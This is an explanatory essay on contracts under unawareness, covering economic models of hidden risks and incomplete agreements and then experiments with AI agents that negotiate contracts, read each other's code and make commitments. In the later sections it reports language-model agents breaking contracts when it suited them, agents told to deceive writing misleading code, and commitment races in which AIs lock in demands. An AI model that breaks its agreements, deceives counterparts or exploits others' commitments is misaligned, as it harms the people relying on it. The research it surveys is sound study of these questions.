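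Competition helps the owner, because an insurer can win her business by telling her what the others left out. When several insurers all know the risks, there is an equilibrium in which they cover every loss at its expected cost, which is 108 in the first example. If at least one unforeseen loss is as bad for her as the risks she already knows about, she is certain to learn of some new risk in any symmetric equilibrium. If all the unforeseen losses are small, the insurers may leave her unaware even when they compete.

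### Ignorance at work

An employer might also mention a risk because doing so may motivate the employee. *Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard* (Auster, 2012) considers a firm's owner who is hiring a manager and knows that one of the firm's products might harm consumers and have to be recalled. The manager has never thought of this, but could make a recall less likely by working carefully.

Suppose the manager will take the job for an expected payment of 100 and hasn't thought of the possibility of a recall. The owner can promise 100 in every situation the manager has thought of and nothing otherwise. If there is a 30% chance of a recall even when the manager works hard, this costs the owner only 70 on average. If the chance is 1%, it costs 99, so not mentioning recalls saves very little. But suppose careless work would raise the chance of a recall from 1% to 20%. A recall would then be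 good evidence of carelessness, and the owner could motivate the manager by cutting their pay if one happened, but would have to tell the manager about that possibility in advance.

Auster finds that the owner should reveal events that are unlikely if the manager works hard but are strong evidence of whether the manager did. If the owner can observe effort directly, the manager needs no incentive based on these events, and the owner reveals nothing. The manager often has no reason to be suspicious, because the contract may look like the best one for the owner given everything the manager knows.

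Workers may also be unaware of things they could do themselves. *Unawareness and Contracts* (Zhao 2010) mentions an employee who doesn't know about training that would raise their productivity, and one who hasn't thought of idling on the computer at work. Employers don't have to pay people to resist a temptation that has never occurred to them. But unaware workers may also miss better ways of doing the job, and knowing about these would make them easier to recruit. *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao 2012) weighs the benefit of giving the worker more choices against the cost of the extra incentives. According to Auster, its main result is that the employer should leave the worker unaware if what the worker does by default is close enough to the ideal. Unawareness can also sustain itself, because the best contracts tend to inform workers when unawareness is rare but not when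 it is common.

Sometimes the party who writes the contract is the one unaware of some contingencies. Zhao's *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* finds that the more contingencies an investor is unaware of, the more projects she tends to leave to an expert's discretion, which gives the expert more reason to keep her unaware.

In the most recent model of this type, by Francetich and Schipper (2025), a buyer is unaware of some of the costs a supplier might have. The supplier can tell her about them before she makes an offer. Suppose she thinks each unit costs either 8 or 10 to make. A supplier whose cost is 15 will correct her, because otherwise she will offer nothing it can accept. A supplier whose cost is 4 would rather be paid as if it were 8, so it keeps quiet. She therefore tends to hear only about possibilities that justify a higher price. An earlier version,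 *Rationalizable screening and disclosure under unawareness* (2023), points out that standard contract theory excludes such situations by assuming that everyone knows all the possible types of supplier.

### Honest disputes

In these models, one party exploits the other's ignorance. But even honest parties can end up in a dispute if each understands only part of the situation. Grant, Kline and Quiggin, in *Differential awareness, ambiguity, and incomplete contracts*, assume that each party's description of the world is less detailed than the world itself. The parties may then disagree about which state has occurred, and therefore about what the contract requires.

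Suppose a farmer and a miller agree that the farmer may deliver less grain after a drought. The farmer thinks of a drought as a lack of rain, and the miller thinks of it as a low river. These usually go together, so neither of them notices the difference. Then one year there is little rain but snowmelt keeps the river high, and each believes that the other is breaking the contract.

Such a clause may not be worth having. If sharing the risk of drought is worth 8 to the pair, but there is a 20% chance of a dispute that costs them 50, the clause loses them 2 on average. *Lost in Translation*, an early draft by Grant, Kline and Quiggin (2006), shows that people who dislike risk may give up the benefits of sharing it to avoid such disputes. The parties may discuss drought at length and still leave it out of the contract because they have doubts about the wording. *A matter of interpretation*,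 by Grant, Kline and Quiggin (2012), applies the idea to liquidated damages, which are sums that the parties fix in advance for a breach. Fixing the sum gives them one less thing to argue about, though they may still disagree about whether a breach occurred.

### Thinking too much before signing

Parties can reduce their ignorance by thinking harder or by hiring lawyers. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2008) studies how much effort they will put into this. The parties in its model are "unaware, but aware that they are unaware". They start with a standard design for a product or a contract, knowing that it may be wrong in some way they haven't identified. Tirole distinguishes foreseeable events from those that people actually foresee. A rise in the price of oil is foreseeable, for example, but the parties may not think of it when they draft the contract.

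A party who discovers the flaw can't sell the discovery, because describing the better design gives it away. A buyer who finds the flaw benefits by avoiding a hold-up later.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the standard design is wrong, in which case it is worth 100 less to the buyer. He finds out only after delivery, and then has to negotiate with the seller to correct it. They split all gains equally. The original price is 10 lower than it would be for a design known to be right, because the seller bears half of the expected loss of 20. A buyer who points out the flaw before signing loses this discount.

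| Cost of correcting the design later | Buyer's saving from finding the flaw early | Joint saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 − 10 = 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 80 − 10 = 70 | 60 |
| 90 | 95 − 10 = 85 | 90 |

In the top row, correcting the design later costs nothing, so the pair gains nothing by finding a flaw early. But if a flaw is found late, the buyer has to pay the seller 50 to correct it. With a 20% chance of a flaw, he would pay a lawyer up to 8 to find out for certain whether there is one. For the pair, the whole fee is wasted, because it can only move money from the seller to the buyer. The buyer's incentive to look for a flaw is also too strong in the middle row, but it is too weak in the bottom row, because part of the benefit goes to the seller.

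These figures assume that the seller doesn't expect the buyer to investigate. If she does expect it, she takes his acceptance of the standard design as a sign that it is probably right, so she offers a smaller discount. He then has even more reason to look for flaws.

The seller might also discover the flaw. In the first two rows she would keep quiet, since she can charge for the correction later, and in the third she would reveal it. Tirole concludes that each party tends to look for bad news about its own position and leave the other to do the same. Parties who expect to deal with each other repeatedly, or who might merge, search less and write less complete contracts. Here the prospect of a merger causes some of the incompleteness that economists often assume leads firms to merge.

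Tirole's buyer doesn't know what the better design looks like, but he knows how much it would be worth and how likely he is to need it. The model explains why people stop thinking before their contracts are complete, but it still relies on the assumption that they can forecast their payoffs.

### Knowing that something is missing

Dekel and colleagues distinguish particular events from events in general to explain how someone can be aware of their own unawareness without contradiction. A person can know that there is something they haven't thought of, but can't know that they are unaware of, say, a new basketball team in Toulouse, because that thought would make them aware of it.

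Unawareness causes trouble for the usual model of knowledge, which has a single set of states and in which a person knows an event if it holds in every state they consider possible. Dekel and colleagues state three requirements for unawareness. A person never knows that they are unaware of an event *E*. Someone unaware of *E* is also unaware of being unaware of it. Someone unaware of *E* also does not know *E*, and does not know that they do not know it.

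By the first requirement, the statement "this person does not know that they are unaware of *E*" is true in every state. In the usual model, people know whatever is true in every state, so the person knows this statement. But if they were unaware of *E*, the other two requirements would imply that they did not know the statement. So under the three requirements, no one in the usual model can be unaware of anything.

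Later models solve the problem by giving people smaller sets of states than the economist has. Zhao's example is a worker considering a job that may have high or low pay and good or bad working conditions. An economist sees four states, but a worker who has never thought about conditions sees only two, "high pay" and "low pay". The worker is missing a whole question, not just some of the answers to it. *Object-based unawareness* (Board and Chung, 2022) provides another foundation, designed to separate what people are unaware of from what they don't know.

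A person could act on a general suspicion by adding "something else" to their list of events. A builder who has met an unplanned problem on one job in five might give it a probability of 20%. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014) is a theory of decisions made under this kind of ignorance. It is harder to decide what "something else" would be worth.

The 1998 survey illustrates how much this matters with the example of a person who can buy an umbrella, save their money or invest it in Haiti, where there might be a revolution.

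| | Umbrella | Save | Invest, no revolution | Invest, revolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 5 | 0 | 10 | −100 |
| No rain | 6 | 8 | 10 | −100 |

If the chance of rain is 50%, the umbrella is worth 5.5 on average and saving is worth 4. Someone who has never thought of a revolution expects 10 from investing, so they invest. Paolo Ghirardato modeled a more cautious person, who recognises that investing could lead to either 10 or −100 and gives some weight to the worse result. This person should buy the umbrella if that weight is above about 4%. But they must know that the worst result is −100, which Ghirardato's model takes as given. If they thought the worst result was −10, they would invest unless the weight was above 22.5%.

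### What a catch-all clause can do

A contract can also include a catch-all clause for events it does not list. Merger agreements, for example, usually have a material-adverse-change clause, which lets a party withdraw before the deal closes if something seriously damages the business. The parties don't have to describe the event in advance, because a catch-all clause settles who may leave, who decides or who bears the loss, and these questions apply whatever happens.

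A catch-all clause can't specify the best response to an event that nobody has imagined. If it prescribes a fixed action, it may do as badly as the clauses that froze LIBOR at its last published rate. It also does little to warn a reader who thinks that the contract already covers everything. Filiz-Ozbay considers an insurance policy that excludes "anything not specified here". The insurer takes this to mean all the risks it chose not to mention. An owner who finds every risk she has thought of in the policy believes the clause excludes nothing, so she doesn't ask for a lower premium. Auster's manager would probably read "no payment otherwise" in the same way as the owner.

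People may undervalue a general term even when it works in their favor. Zhao compares a flight insurance policy that pays $100,000 for death from any cause with one that pays the same amount for death from terrorism, mechanical failure or any other cause. The policies cover the same deaths, but psychological evidence suggests that people will pay more for the second because it brings terrorism to mind.

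A list of examples can, however, weaken the general term beside it. During the 1788 debate over the US Constitution, James Iredell argued that a bill of rights would be dangerous because people might later assume they had given up any right it didn't list. In *Loopholes*, Chung and Lance Fortnow compare his argument with modern arguments for leaving contracts incomplete.

A catch-all also gives parties an excuse to leave for other reasons. A buyer who regrets the price of a merger has a motive to call an ordinary bad quarter a material adverse change. Alice would have a similar excuse if she bound herself to dare unless "something else" came up and she alone decided what counted.

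## Could AI agents write the complete agreements that people do not?

Walmart uses language-model agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). Such systems usually work within approval rules and need a person to sign off. An agent that drafts almost for free could write many more clauses than a lawyer and leave less to a catch-all clause. If it could also forecast its payoffs, it might not need the extra clauses, because under Maskin and Tirole's irrelevance theorem it could write the contract in terms of those payoffs.

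### Drafting costs and proof costs

*Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) divides the costs of a precise contract into front-end and back-end costs. Parties incur front-end costs when they think of contingencies in advance and draft a clause for each, including those that never arise. They incur back-end costs afterwards, when they gather evidence of what happened.

In the model, a buyer hires a contractor whose performance can take any value on a continuous scale. The buyer can fine the contractor only by proving that the performance differed from what the contractor promised. There is a cost for each pair of performance levels that the contract lets the buyer tell apart.

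Suppose a contract treats a range of performance as a single level, and the buyer considers splitting that range in half. The drafter must distinguish every performance in the upper half from every one in the lower half, so the drafting cost grows with the square of the range's width. The benefit grows with the cube of the width, because a narrower range affects fewer contractors and each was already closer to the ideal level.

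| Width of the range | Benefit of splitting it | Drafting cost | Drafting cost if drafting becomes 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 10 |
| 1/10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Cheaper drafting makes the second split worthwhile, but not the third. Corrao and colleagues prove that with any front-end cost, however small, the best contract has a finite number of levels. The upper limit on that number is roughly 6 plus a term inversely proportional to the drafting cost per comparison, so making drafting a hundred times cheaper would raise a limit of 10 to 406. Higher stakes alone do not raise the limit, which may be why billion-dollar contracts still contain phrases like "reasonable care".

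With back-end costs alone, even large ones, the best contract distinguishes infinitely many levels, because adding a level does not raise proof costs for contractors who choose an existing one. When the buyer faces both kinds of cost, the number of levels is finite again.

*Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) applies this result to language models, which can draft clauses and list unusual cases at negligible cost, and so should make contracts more complete. But Rinehart doubts that a court would accept an agent's logs or explanations as proof of a breach. American states also restrict who may draft legal documents for other people, and Rinehart suspects that a court would throw out a contract negotiated by two AI agents.

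On this view, AI reduces the cost of drafting more than the cost of proof. In the model, contracts would become more precise even if proof were expensive, but this assumes that proof is always available at some price. If no evidence would convince a court, a clause is worthless however cheaply an agent wrote it. Corrao and colleagues add that writing a contract in terms of payoffs would not by itself remove the need for evidence, because a party usually cannot establish a breach just by claiming that it lost money.

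AI may also make disputes cheaper in another way. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked language models to work it out from the remaining text, which they did nearly nine times in ten. This could help a court decide what a contract requires, but not factual questions such as whether goods arrived on time. The parties had negotiated the hidden terms, so the rest of the contract could contain clues to them. It may contain no clues about how to handle an event that neither party had conceived of.

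Even low costs can prevent a contract if the parties have to pay them before they bargain. *Costly Coasian Contracts* argues that such costs, whatever their relative size, can leave the parties with an incomplete contract or none at all. For example, a deal might be worth 10 and cost each side 1 to prepare. If one side expects to get only 0.5 of the gain, it won't prepare, and there will be no deal. This is another case of the hold-up problem, in which preparation is the sunk investment.

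*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) considers complete contracts practically infeasible for AI systems, partly because nobody can list every possible outcome. A formula can sometimes replace the list, as Maskin's price formula does by covering infinitely many values and costs in one line, but it covers only the quantities its author thought to include. Corrao and colleagues' model likewise assumes that the buyer knows the whole performance scale in advance. Lower drafting costs let the buyer divide that scale more finely, but don't extend it.

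### Experiments with contracts between AI agents

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied contracts between agents that learn by trial and error. One agent proposes payments that depend on what everyone does, and the contract takes effect if all the others accept. Their simplest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. Under a contract that makes a defector pay a cooperator 1.5, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

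They prove that if the agents can observe everything and can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. The other agents will reject any contract that leaves them worse off than having none, so the agent proposing the contract can get at most the highest possible total minus what the others would get without one. A contract that fines every departure from the best joint plan gives the proposer this maximum, so the proposer offers it and keeps the entire gain. The result can fail if more than one agent can propose contracts.

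The experiments used five games with groups of two, four and eight agents. In one game, the agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, and the contract pays agents for each piece of rubbish they remove. Ordinary training did poorly in this game with four or more agents, probably because the agents had not learned what each contract was worth to them. When the researchers had agents practise under randomly chosen contracts first, the total reward in the three more complex games nearly always matched or exceeded what a single central controller achieved.

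These agents learned to forecast their payoffs by practising for millions of steps in the world where the contract would apply. They could not have practised for an event that never occurred there. The researchers also designed the contracts by hand and left the agents to choose a single number. The software made the payments automatically, so no agent could break a contract.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let six language models write their own contracts in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Each player proposed a set of payments, the players voted, and all of them had to accept the winning proposal. The paper compared these contracts with repeated play against the same partner and with letting a mediator choose the moves. In the table, 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which users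 switch to whichever models earn the most.

| Arrangement | Average payoff, all models equally common | Average payoff after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The contracts benefited some models more than others. One version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 114% of the full-cooperation payoff, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%, apparently because it was sometimes too generous.

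Again, the players could not break an accepted contract. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents could break their contracts, and did when it suited them. Telling them not to reduced the breaches but often left the agents substantially worse off. The agents also left out contingencies that they could have put into plain words, and got less value from their contracts than a simple rule for making concessions did. So an agent that can easily write more clauses will not necessarily write the useful ones. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a test in which agents negotiate contracts in formats ranging from plain language to code.

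### Could AI agents use a contract written in payoffs?

None of these experiments included Maskin and Tirole's challenge game, so how well AI agents would play it is largely a matter of inference.

The most demanding assumption is that the parties can forecast their payoffs. An AI agent can study thousands of past contracts and simulate many possible futures, so it will probably overlook less than a person would. Language models can also design good contracts when researchers supply the payoffs, as Tewolde and colleagues did. In one of their games, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did. But the agents in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* missed contingencies when they had to decide what to include. Advanced agents may also deal mostly with other advanced agents, which could invent new courses of action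 as fast as their partners learn to predict the old ones.

AI agents seem better able than people to follow a long chain of reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues included a game in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but whoever named it gets $2 extra and the other player loses $2. The best reply to $5 is therefore $4, the best reply to $4 is $3, and so on down to $2. The newer models almost always defected in all four games when they played only once. They may have known the puzzle from their training data, though. Two weaker models also struggled to use contracts even in a simpler coordination game.

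Spite should also be less of a problem. Another model classified the reasons the agents gave for their decisions, and competitiveness and dislike of unequal outcomes almost never appeared. But the researchers had told the agents to maximise their own points, and an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones. A commitment can also have the same effect as spite. If an agent, like Kokotajlo's two AI systems, has bound itself to punish every demand it considers unfair, it will refuse a challenger's offer even when refusing leaves it worse off.

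Software could make renegotiation harder. Maskin imagines a buyer who answers a challenge by pressing a computer key that draws the random fine before anyone can cancel it. AI agents could run the whole contract this way. But they could also renegotiate faster than people can, and their owners might replace the program, as the people who ran Ethereum's computers did. Even if nobody could change the program, its owners could still sign a second contract that reverses the effects of the first.

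The random fine works only on a party that dislikes risk. An agent that maximises its expected money would be indifferent to it. Developers could make their agents dislike risk, but a company with thousands of contracts would probably not want this, since its gains and losses average out across them. AI agents may therefore meet this assumption less often than people do.

### Reading the other side's code

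The challenge game also requires each party to know what the other knows. Programs have an advantage over people here because they can show each other their code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it moves. In a program equilibrium, no player would gain by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs.

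*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a simple program, which it credits to McAfee, that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Suppose each player's payoff is 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Two players who submit this program then get 3 each, while a player who submits anything else against it faces a defector and gets at most 1. According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure for itself.

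Being able to read the other side's program might help with the challenge game. Many students in the Melbourne experiment lied because they feared that the seller would challenge an honest report. A buyer who could read the seller's program would know whether it ever challenged honest reports.

However, McAfee's program defects if the other program contains even one extra space. Programs could instead cooperate whenever they can prove that the other will, but *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that this has worked only for programs in a specially built logical language. In a 2013 tournament for ordinary programs, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Simulating the other program is also difficult, because if each program simulates the other, the simulations never end. In Caspar Oesterheld's solution, each program occasionally cooperates without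 running the simulation, so the chain eventually ends.

Language models can read code without needing an exact match or a formal proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner showed them 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with random characters. The programs came from a research library, so their authors were presumably not trying to deceive readers.

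In a second experiment, agents wrote their own programs and revised them over ten rounds. Agents told to deceive wrote some code mainly to mislead their opponents, but they did not earn much more than those opponents.

Glass replaced code with short strategies in plain language. A language model reads both players' strategies and applies one player's to decide whether that player shares a sum of money or keeps it all. Of nine strategies, sharing with anyone who would share in return scored highest, at 59.1, while always keeping the money scored 40.4. Two other language models matched the first on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions.

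Plain language is less brittle than code, but a reader can misunderstand it. Under Glass's scoring, losing one share lowers a player's score about as much as giving five, so how others interpret a strategy matters a great deal. The winning strategy also has a gap: when two players use it, sharing and keeping are equally consistent with their instructions. The language model chose sharing, but a less generous interpreter could have chosen keeping.

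Small doubts about code could also bring back the fragility that Aghion and colleagues found in the challenge game, though their result concerns doubts about what a good is worth, so applying it to code is an inference. Suppose a good is equally likely to have a high or low value, and a seller's estimate of that value is wrong 1% of the time. The seller has read the buyer's program and is 99.9% sure that it reports honestly. If the seller's estimate is high but the program reports a low value, the odds are about ten to one that the estimate is wrong, so the seller does not challenge the report. A dishonest program that passes inspection therefore escapes the fine, which gives people a reason to write one.

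*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) finds a similar problem when others learn about a commitment only by watching what an agent does. In that case, the commitment that would be ideal if everyone could see it is generally a bad choice. For example, a supplier might gain 10 by skimping on a delivery and owe 50 if an inspector noticed. Inspecting 20% of deliveries is just enough to deter this, but a supplier who has seen only a few inspections might estimate the rate at 19% and skimp. Inspecting 25% would cost more but leave room for such errors.

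The program also has to control what the agent does. Most advanced agents run on neural networks, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. Such an agent can offer a readable program as a commitment only if it lets that program make the decision.

### Events missing from the agreement

In the experiments by Christoffersen, Tewolde, Sistla, Glass and their colleagues, no new kind of event occurred after the agents had committed. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* comes closer to testing unforeseen contingencies, because its agents left out contingencies they could have included, though they may have thought of those events and still omitted them.

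Researchers could test this with the method that Dekel and colleagues proposed for people. Before the agents signed, they would tell half of the agents that an event "might or might not happen". If those agents wrote different contracts from the rest, the event had probably not occurred to them before they were told. The researchers could then make the event happen and compare how the two groups' contracts performed.

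Unforeseen events already happen outside the laboratory. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two AI agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. A spending limit would have stopped them even if nobody had foreseen the loop, but it would also stop an agent whose costs had risen for a good reason.

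## When should an AI agent's commitment give way to something it did not foresee?

An agent that accepts a spending limit often can't tell whether the limit will protect its owner or get in the way. Alice has the same difficulty when she commits to not swerving in the game of Chicken. She loses nothing if the other driver swerves, 1 if she swerves and he doesn't, and 10 if they crash.

### A driver Alice had not thought of

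In the version of the game that Macé and colleagues analyse, the other driver moves first, and Alice sees him dare. She had thought this impossible, because a driver who foresaw her policy would have swerved. It then occurs to her that he may be the "crazy" type, who dares whatever her policy is. Such a driver may still be rational. He may have committed to daring because of an idea of fairness that Alice has never considered, or he may have predicted her wrongly.

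A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and carries on with its plan, which in this example makes it crash. If the discovery is a rule that makes the planned action impossible, the agent can't carry on at all.

An open-minded agent asks what probability *p* it should have given to crazy drivers at the start if it had thought of them. The agent then follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. By the earlier arithmetic, Alice should swerve if *p* is above one in ten.

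This differs from asking how likely it is that the driver in front of Alice is crazy. If normal drivers swerve when they foresee that she will dare, a driver who dares is almost certainly crazy, and someone deciding on the spot would swerve. But if *p* is 5%, Alice still dares and crashes under the open-minded policy, because her average loss over all the drivers she might have met is 0.5 if she dares and 1 if she swerves. The policy lets her correct an oversight, but not back out of a risk that she would have accepted with full awareness.

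The theory doesn't specify *p*. If Alice considers the two types equally likely, daring is worth −5 and she swerves. Macé and colleagues call this choice of probabilities unrealistic and suggest thinking about how potential opponents came to reason as they do. A popular rule for awareness growth, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. Alice had considered only one type of driver, so any value of *p* satisfies the rule. Whether she swerves or crashes depends on *p*, which she has to work out after the other driver has dared.

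### Exploiting an open mind

Suppose *p* is 20%. A normal driver can predict that if he dares, Alice will think of crazy drivers and swerve. He therefore dares.

| Alice's policy | Against a normal driver (80%) | Against a crazy driver (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Swerve if the other driver dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice's open-mindedness loses her 1 against four drivers in five and saves her 9 against the fifth. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that looks best under its revised probabilities. They describe a cautious variant that does not revise when revising would let someone exploit it. That variant always dares here and gets −2, and they think it overweights avoiding exploitation. If Alice had known about crazy drivers from the start, she would have swerved, and normal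 drivers would have exploited that too.

Kokotajlo, who described the danger of agents racing to commit in *The Commitment Races problem*, objected that the race continues in another form. Someone who knows that Alice is open-minded can commit to a strange strategy, let her find out, and rely on her to revise her probabilities and give in. He sees this as no better than ordinary exploitation, in which people threaten an agent because they know it gives in to threats. Macé and colleagues replied that Alice's open-mindedness gives other agents an incentive only to tell her things she would have wanted to know at the start.

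Their reply is convincing if the other drivers can't affect *p*, but weaker if they can choose to become crazy. When 5% of drivers are crazy, Alice dares, so a normal driver who turned himself into a crazy one would crash. But if enough drivers did this together to raise the share above 10%, she would swerve for all of them. A developer with thousands of copies of one agent might be able to arrange that. Kokotajlo did accept that the probabilities Alice should have started with are probably harder to influence than her current beliefs.

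Alice could also have set aside some probability for "something else" before she committed, like a builder who allows for unforeseen problems. Macé and colleagues agree that she should, and that doing so might prevent some rash commitments. She would still have to decide whether to revise her policy once she learned what the "something else" was.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives an example closer to real bargaining. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and each needs some time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's. Each could promise to back down if the demands clashed, but it might fear that the other would exploit the promise by demanding more.

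The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* is more optimistic about superintelligent agents. It argues that an agent that commits blindly is either stupid or was created by something more intelligent, in which case others will bargain with the creator instead. This does little to address Macé and colleagues' worry about early systems, which may commit before they can reason that well.

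### Four ways out of a commitment

In contract terms, Alice's change of policy is a unilateral revision. It is more like a tenant's right to end a lease early than a renegotiation, because nobody else has to agree and she offers nothing in return. Landlords who grant such a right often charge a fee or attach conditions. The table compares several ways of letting Alice out of her commitment, using the same payoffs as before.

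| Design | What Alice does if the other driver dares | Average if 5% are crazy | Average if 20% are crazy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | Dares | −0.5 | −2 |
| Free exit | Swerves | −1 | −1 |
| Exit at a price of 5 | Pays and swerves | −6 | −6 |
| Exit at a price of 10 | Dares | −0.5 | −2 |
| Exit only if the other driver consents | Swerves if he agrees | −1.45 | −2.8 |
| Open-minded revision | Swerves if *p* is above 10% | −0.5 | −1 |

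A free exit leaves Alice where she would be with no commitment, because normal drivers know that she will swerve.

Charging her to use the exit doesn't help in this game. If the price is below 9, she would rather pay than crash, so normal drivers still dare and she also has to pay. If the price is above 9, she would rather crash than pay, so the exit has no effect.

The consent rule does worse than either never letting Alice leave her commitment or letting her leave freely. A normal driver who has dared wants Alice to swerve, so he agrees at once to release her, and she loses the benefit of her commitment. A crazy driver may refuse, since Macé and colleagues allow that he might prefer to crash, so the rule can hold Alice to her commitment when she most needs to leave it.

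Requiring consent works much better for promises than for threats, because the person who was promised something would lose by the change and so has a reason to refuse. The driver Alice threatens would be glad to let her back down. A rule that both sides must consent can therefore protect a supply agreement between two AI agents, but not a threat that one of them makes against the other.

Open-minded revision matches the best of the other designs in both columns, but this assumes that Alice estimates *p* correctly and that normal drivers trust her to apply the rule honestly. Once the other driver has dared, Alice would like to find that *p* is above 10%, and in this design nobody else checks her estimate.

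### Escape at a price

A penalty for breaking a commitment is more useful when the stakes vary. Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, studied a government that wants to promise low inflation. It may later be tempted to allow more inflation to boost output, but if people expect this, it gets the inflation without the boost. Appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does lowers average inflation, but the banker then responds badly to shocks to output.

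In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, the government keeps the right to dismiss the central banker, but loses something by using it. Suppose it would lose 10 by dismissing the banker, and a strict policy would lose it 3 in a mild recession and 50 in a depression. In a mild recession, the government would lose more by dismissing the banker than by accepting the strict policy, so the banker keeps to the policy. In a depression, dismissal would be the smaller loss, so the banker relaxes the policy to avoid being dismissed. The government doesn't have to say in advance what might cause a depression.

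The same arrangement can help Alice if crashes differ in severity. Suppose 5% of drivers are crazy, and there is a 2% chance that Alice would lose 1,000 in a crash instead of 10, perhaps because she is carrying passengers. Both drivers can see the stakes when they meet.

| Design | Average cost when a crash costs 10 | Average cost when a crash costs 1,000 | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
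| No exit | 0.5 | 50 | −1.49 |
| Free exit | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Exit at a price of 10 | 0.5 | 11 | −0.71 |

With a price of 10, Alice keeps her commitment in ordinary encounters and leaves in the dangerous ones. Normal drivers take advantage of her when she has passengers, and the 11 in the table includes this. She could have chosen the price without thinking of passengers. She only had to understand the ordinary case, where a crash costs 10 and any price slightly above 9 stops her from leaving.

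The other driver should not receive the payment, because that would give him a reason to create emergencies. He may have a reason even without it, because if he can raise the cost of a crash from 10 to 20, Alice will pay the 10 and swerve. Governments that fix their exchange rate but reserve the right to devalue in a crisis have a similar problem, since investors who expect a devaluation can help to cause the crisis. A price also deters an AI agent only if the agent, or whoever controls it, minds paying.

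### How much discretion to leave

An agent may need some flexibility every day, not just in emergencies. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, consider a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend, and who will learn only later how much they need the money this year. If an outsider could verify that need, a contract could set the spending for each level of it. But only the person knows it, so any freedom to respond to a real need is also freedom to give in to temptation.

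For example, a person with 100 to divide between this year and next plans to spend 33 this year if their need is low and 60 if it is high. When the time comes, they give next year only 60% of the weight they had planned to, so if free to choose, they would spend about 45 or 71. (These figures assume logarithmic utility, with this year's spending weighted 0.5 when the need is low and 1.5 when it is high.) A strict rule that fixed one amount would ignore the need altogether.

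The person can do better by allowing themselves only two choices, 33 and 60. When the need is low, they slightly prefer 33, because spending 60 would leave too little for next year. When it is high, they choose 60. The plan therefore works perfectly even though nobody can check the need. If the temptation were stronger, so that the person gave next year only half its proper weight, they would take 60 in both cases and the plan would fail.

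Amador and colleagues prove that when the need can take any value in a range, the best rule always includes a minimum level of savings, so everyone whose need is above a certain point spends the same amount. Without this limit, people with the greatest needs would spend more than they had planned to at any level of need, so the extra freedom would only let them give in to temptation. Sometimes the best rule also involves wasting money. If there are three levels of need and the middle one is rare, it may be worth making the middle choice wasteful so that people with low needs don't take it. This waste works like the price of Alice's exit.

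This seems to conflict with Lohmann's result, where the commitment gives way in the most extreme cases. In Amador and colleagues' model, the planner knows the full range of needs and how likely each is, so a claim to need more than the limit can't be a reason to lift it. An unforeseen event may create a need outside that range. A sensible design for an AI agent might therefore combine the two, letting the agent choose freely up to a limit and go beyond it only by accepting a penalty. Halac and Yared, who extend this approach to government budgets, observe that fiscal constitutions can't prescribe a policy for every contingency.

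### Committing to a payoff instead of an act

Alice had foreseen every payoff in the original game but had failed to see how likely the worst one was. She could therefore have borrowed Maskin and Tirole's idea and written her commitment in terms of results. For example, she could have resolved to dare unless she came to believe that this policy had more than a one-in-ten chance of ending in a crash. This would have covered crazy drivers, drivers with faulty brakes and any others she had not imagined.

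The resolution has to refer to the chance of a crash as judged from the start. If she resolved instead to do whatever gives the best payoff now, she would swerve every time someone dared, so she would have the free exit again. Worded correctly, her resolution amounts to open-minded updatelessness in this game, and a normal driver can exploit it in the same way.

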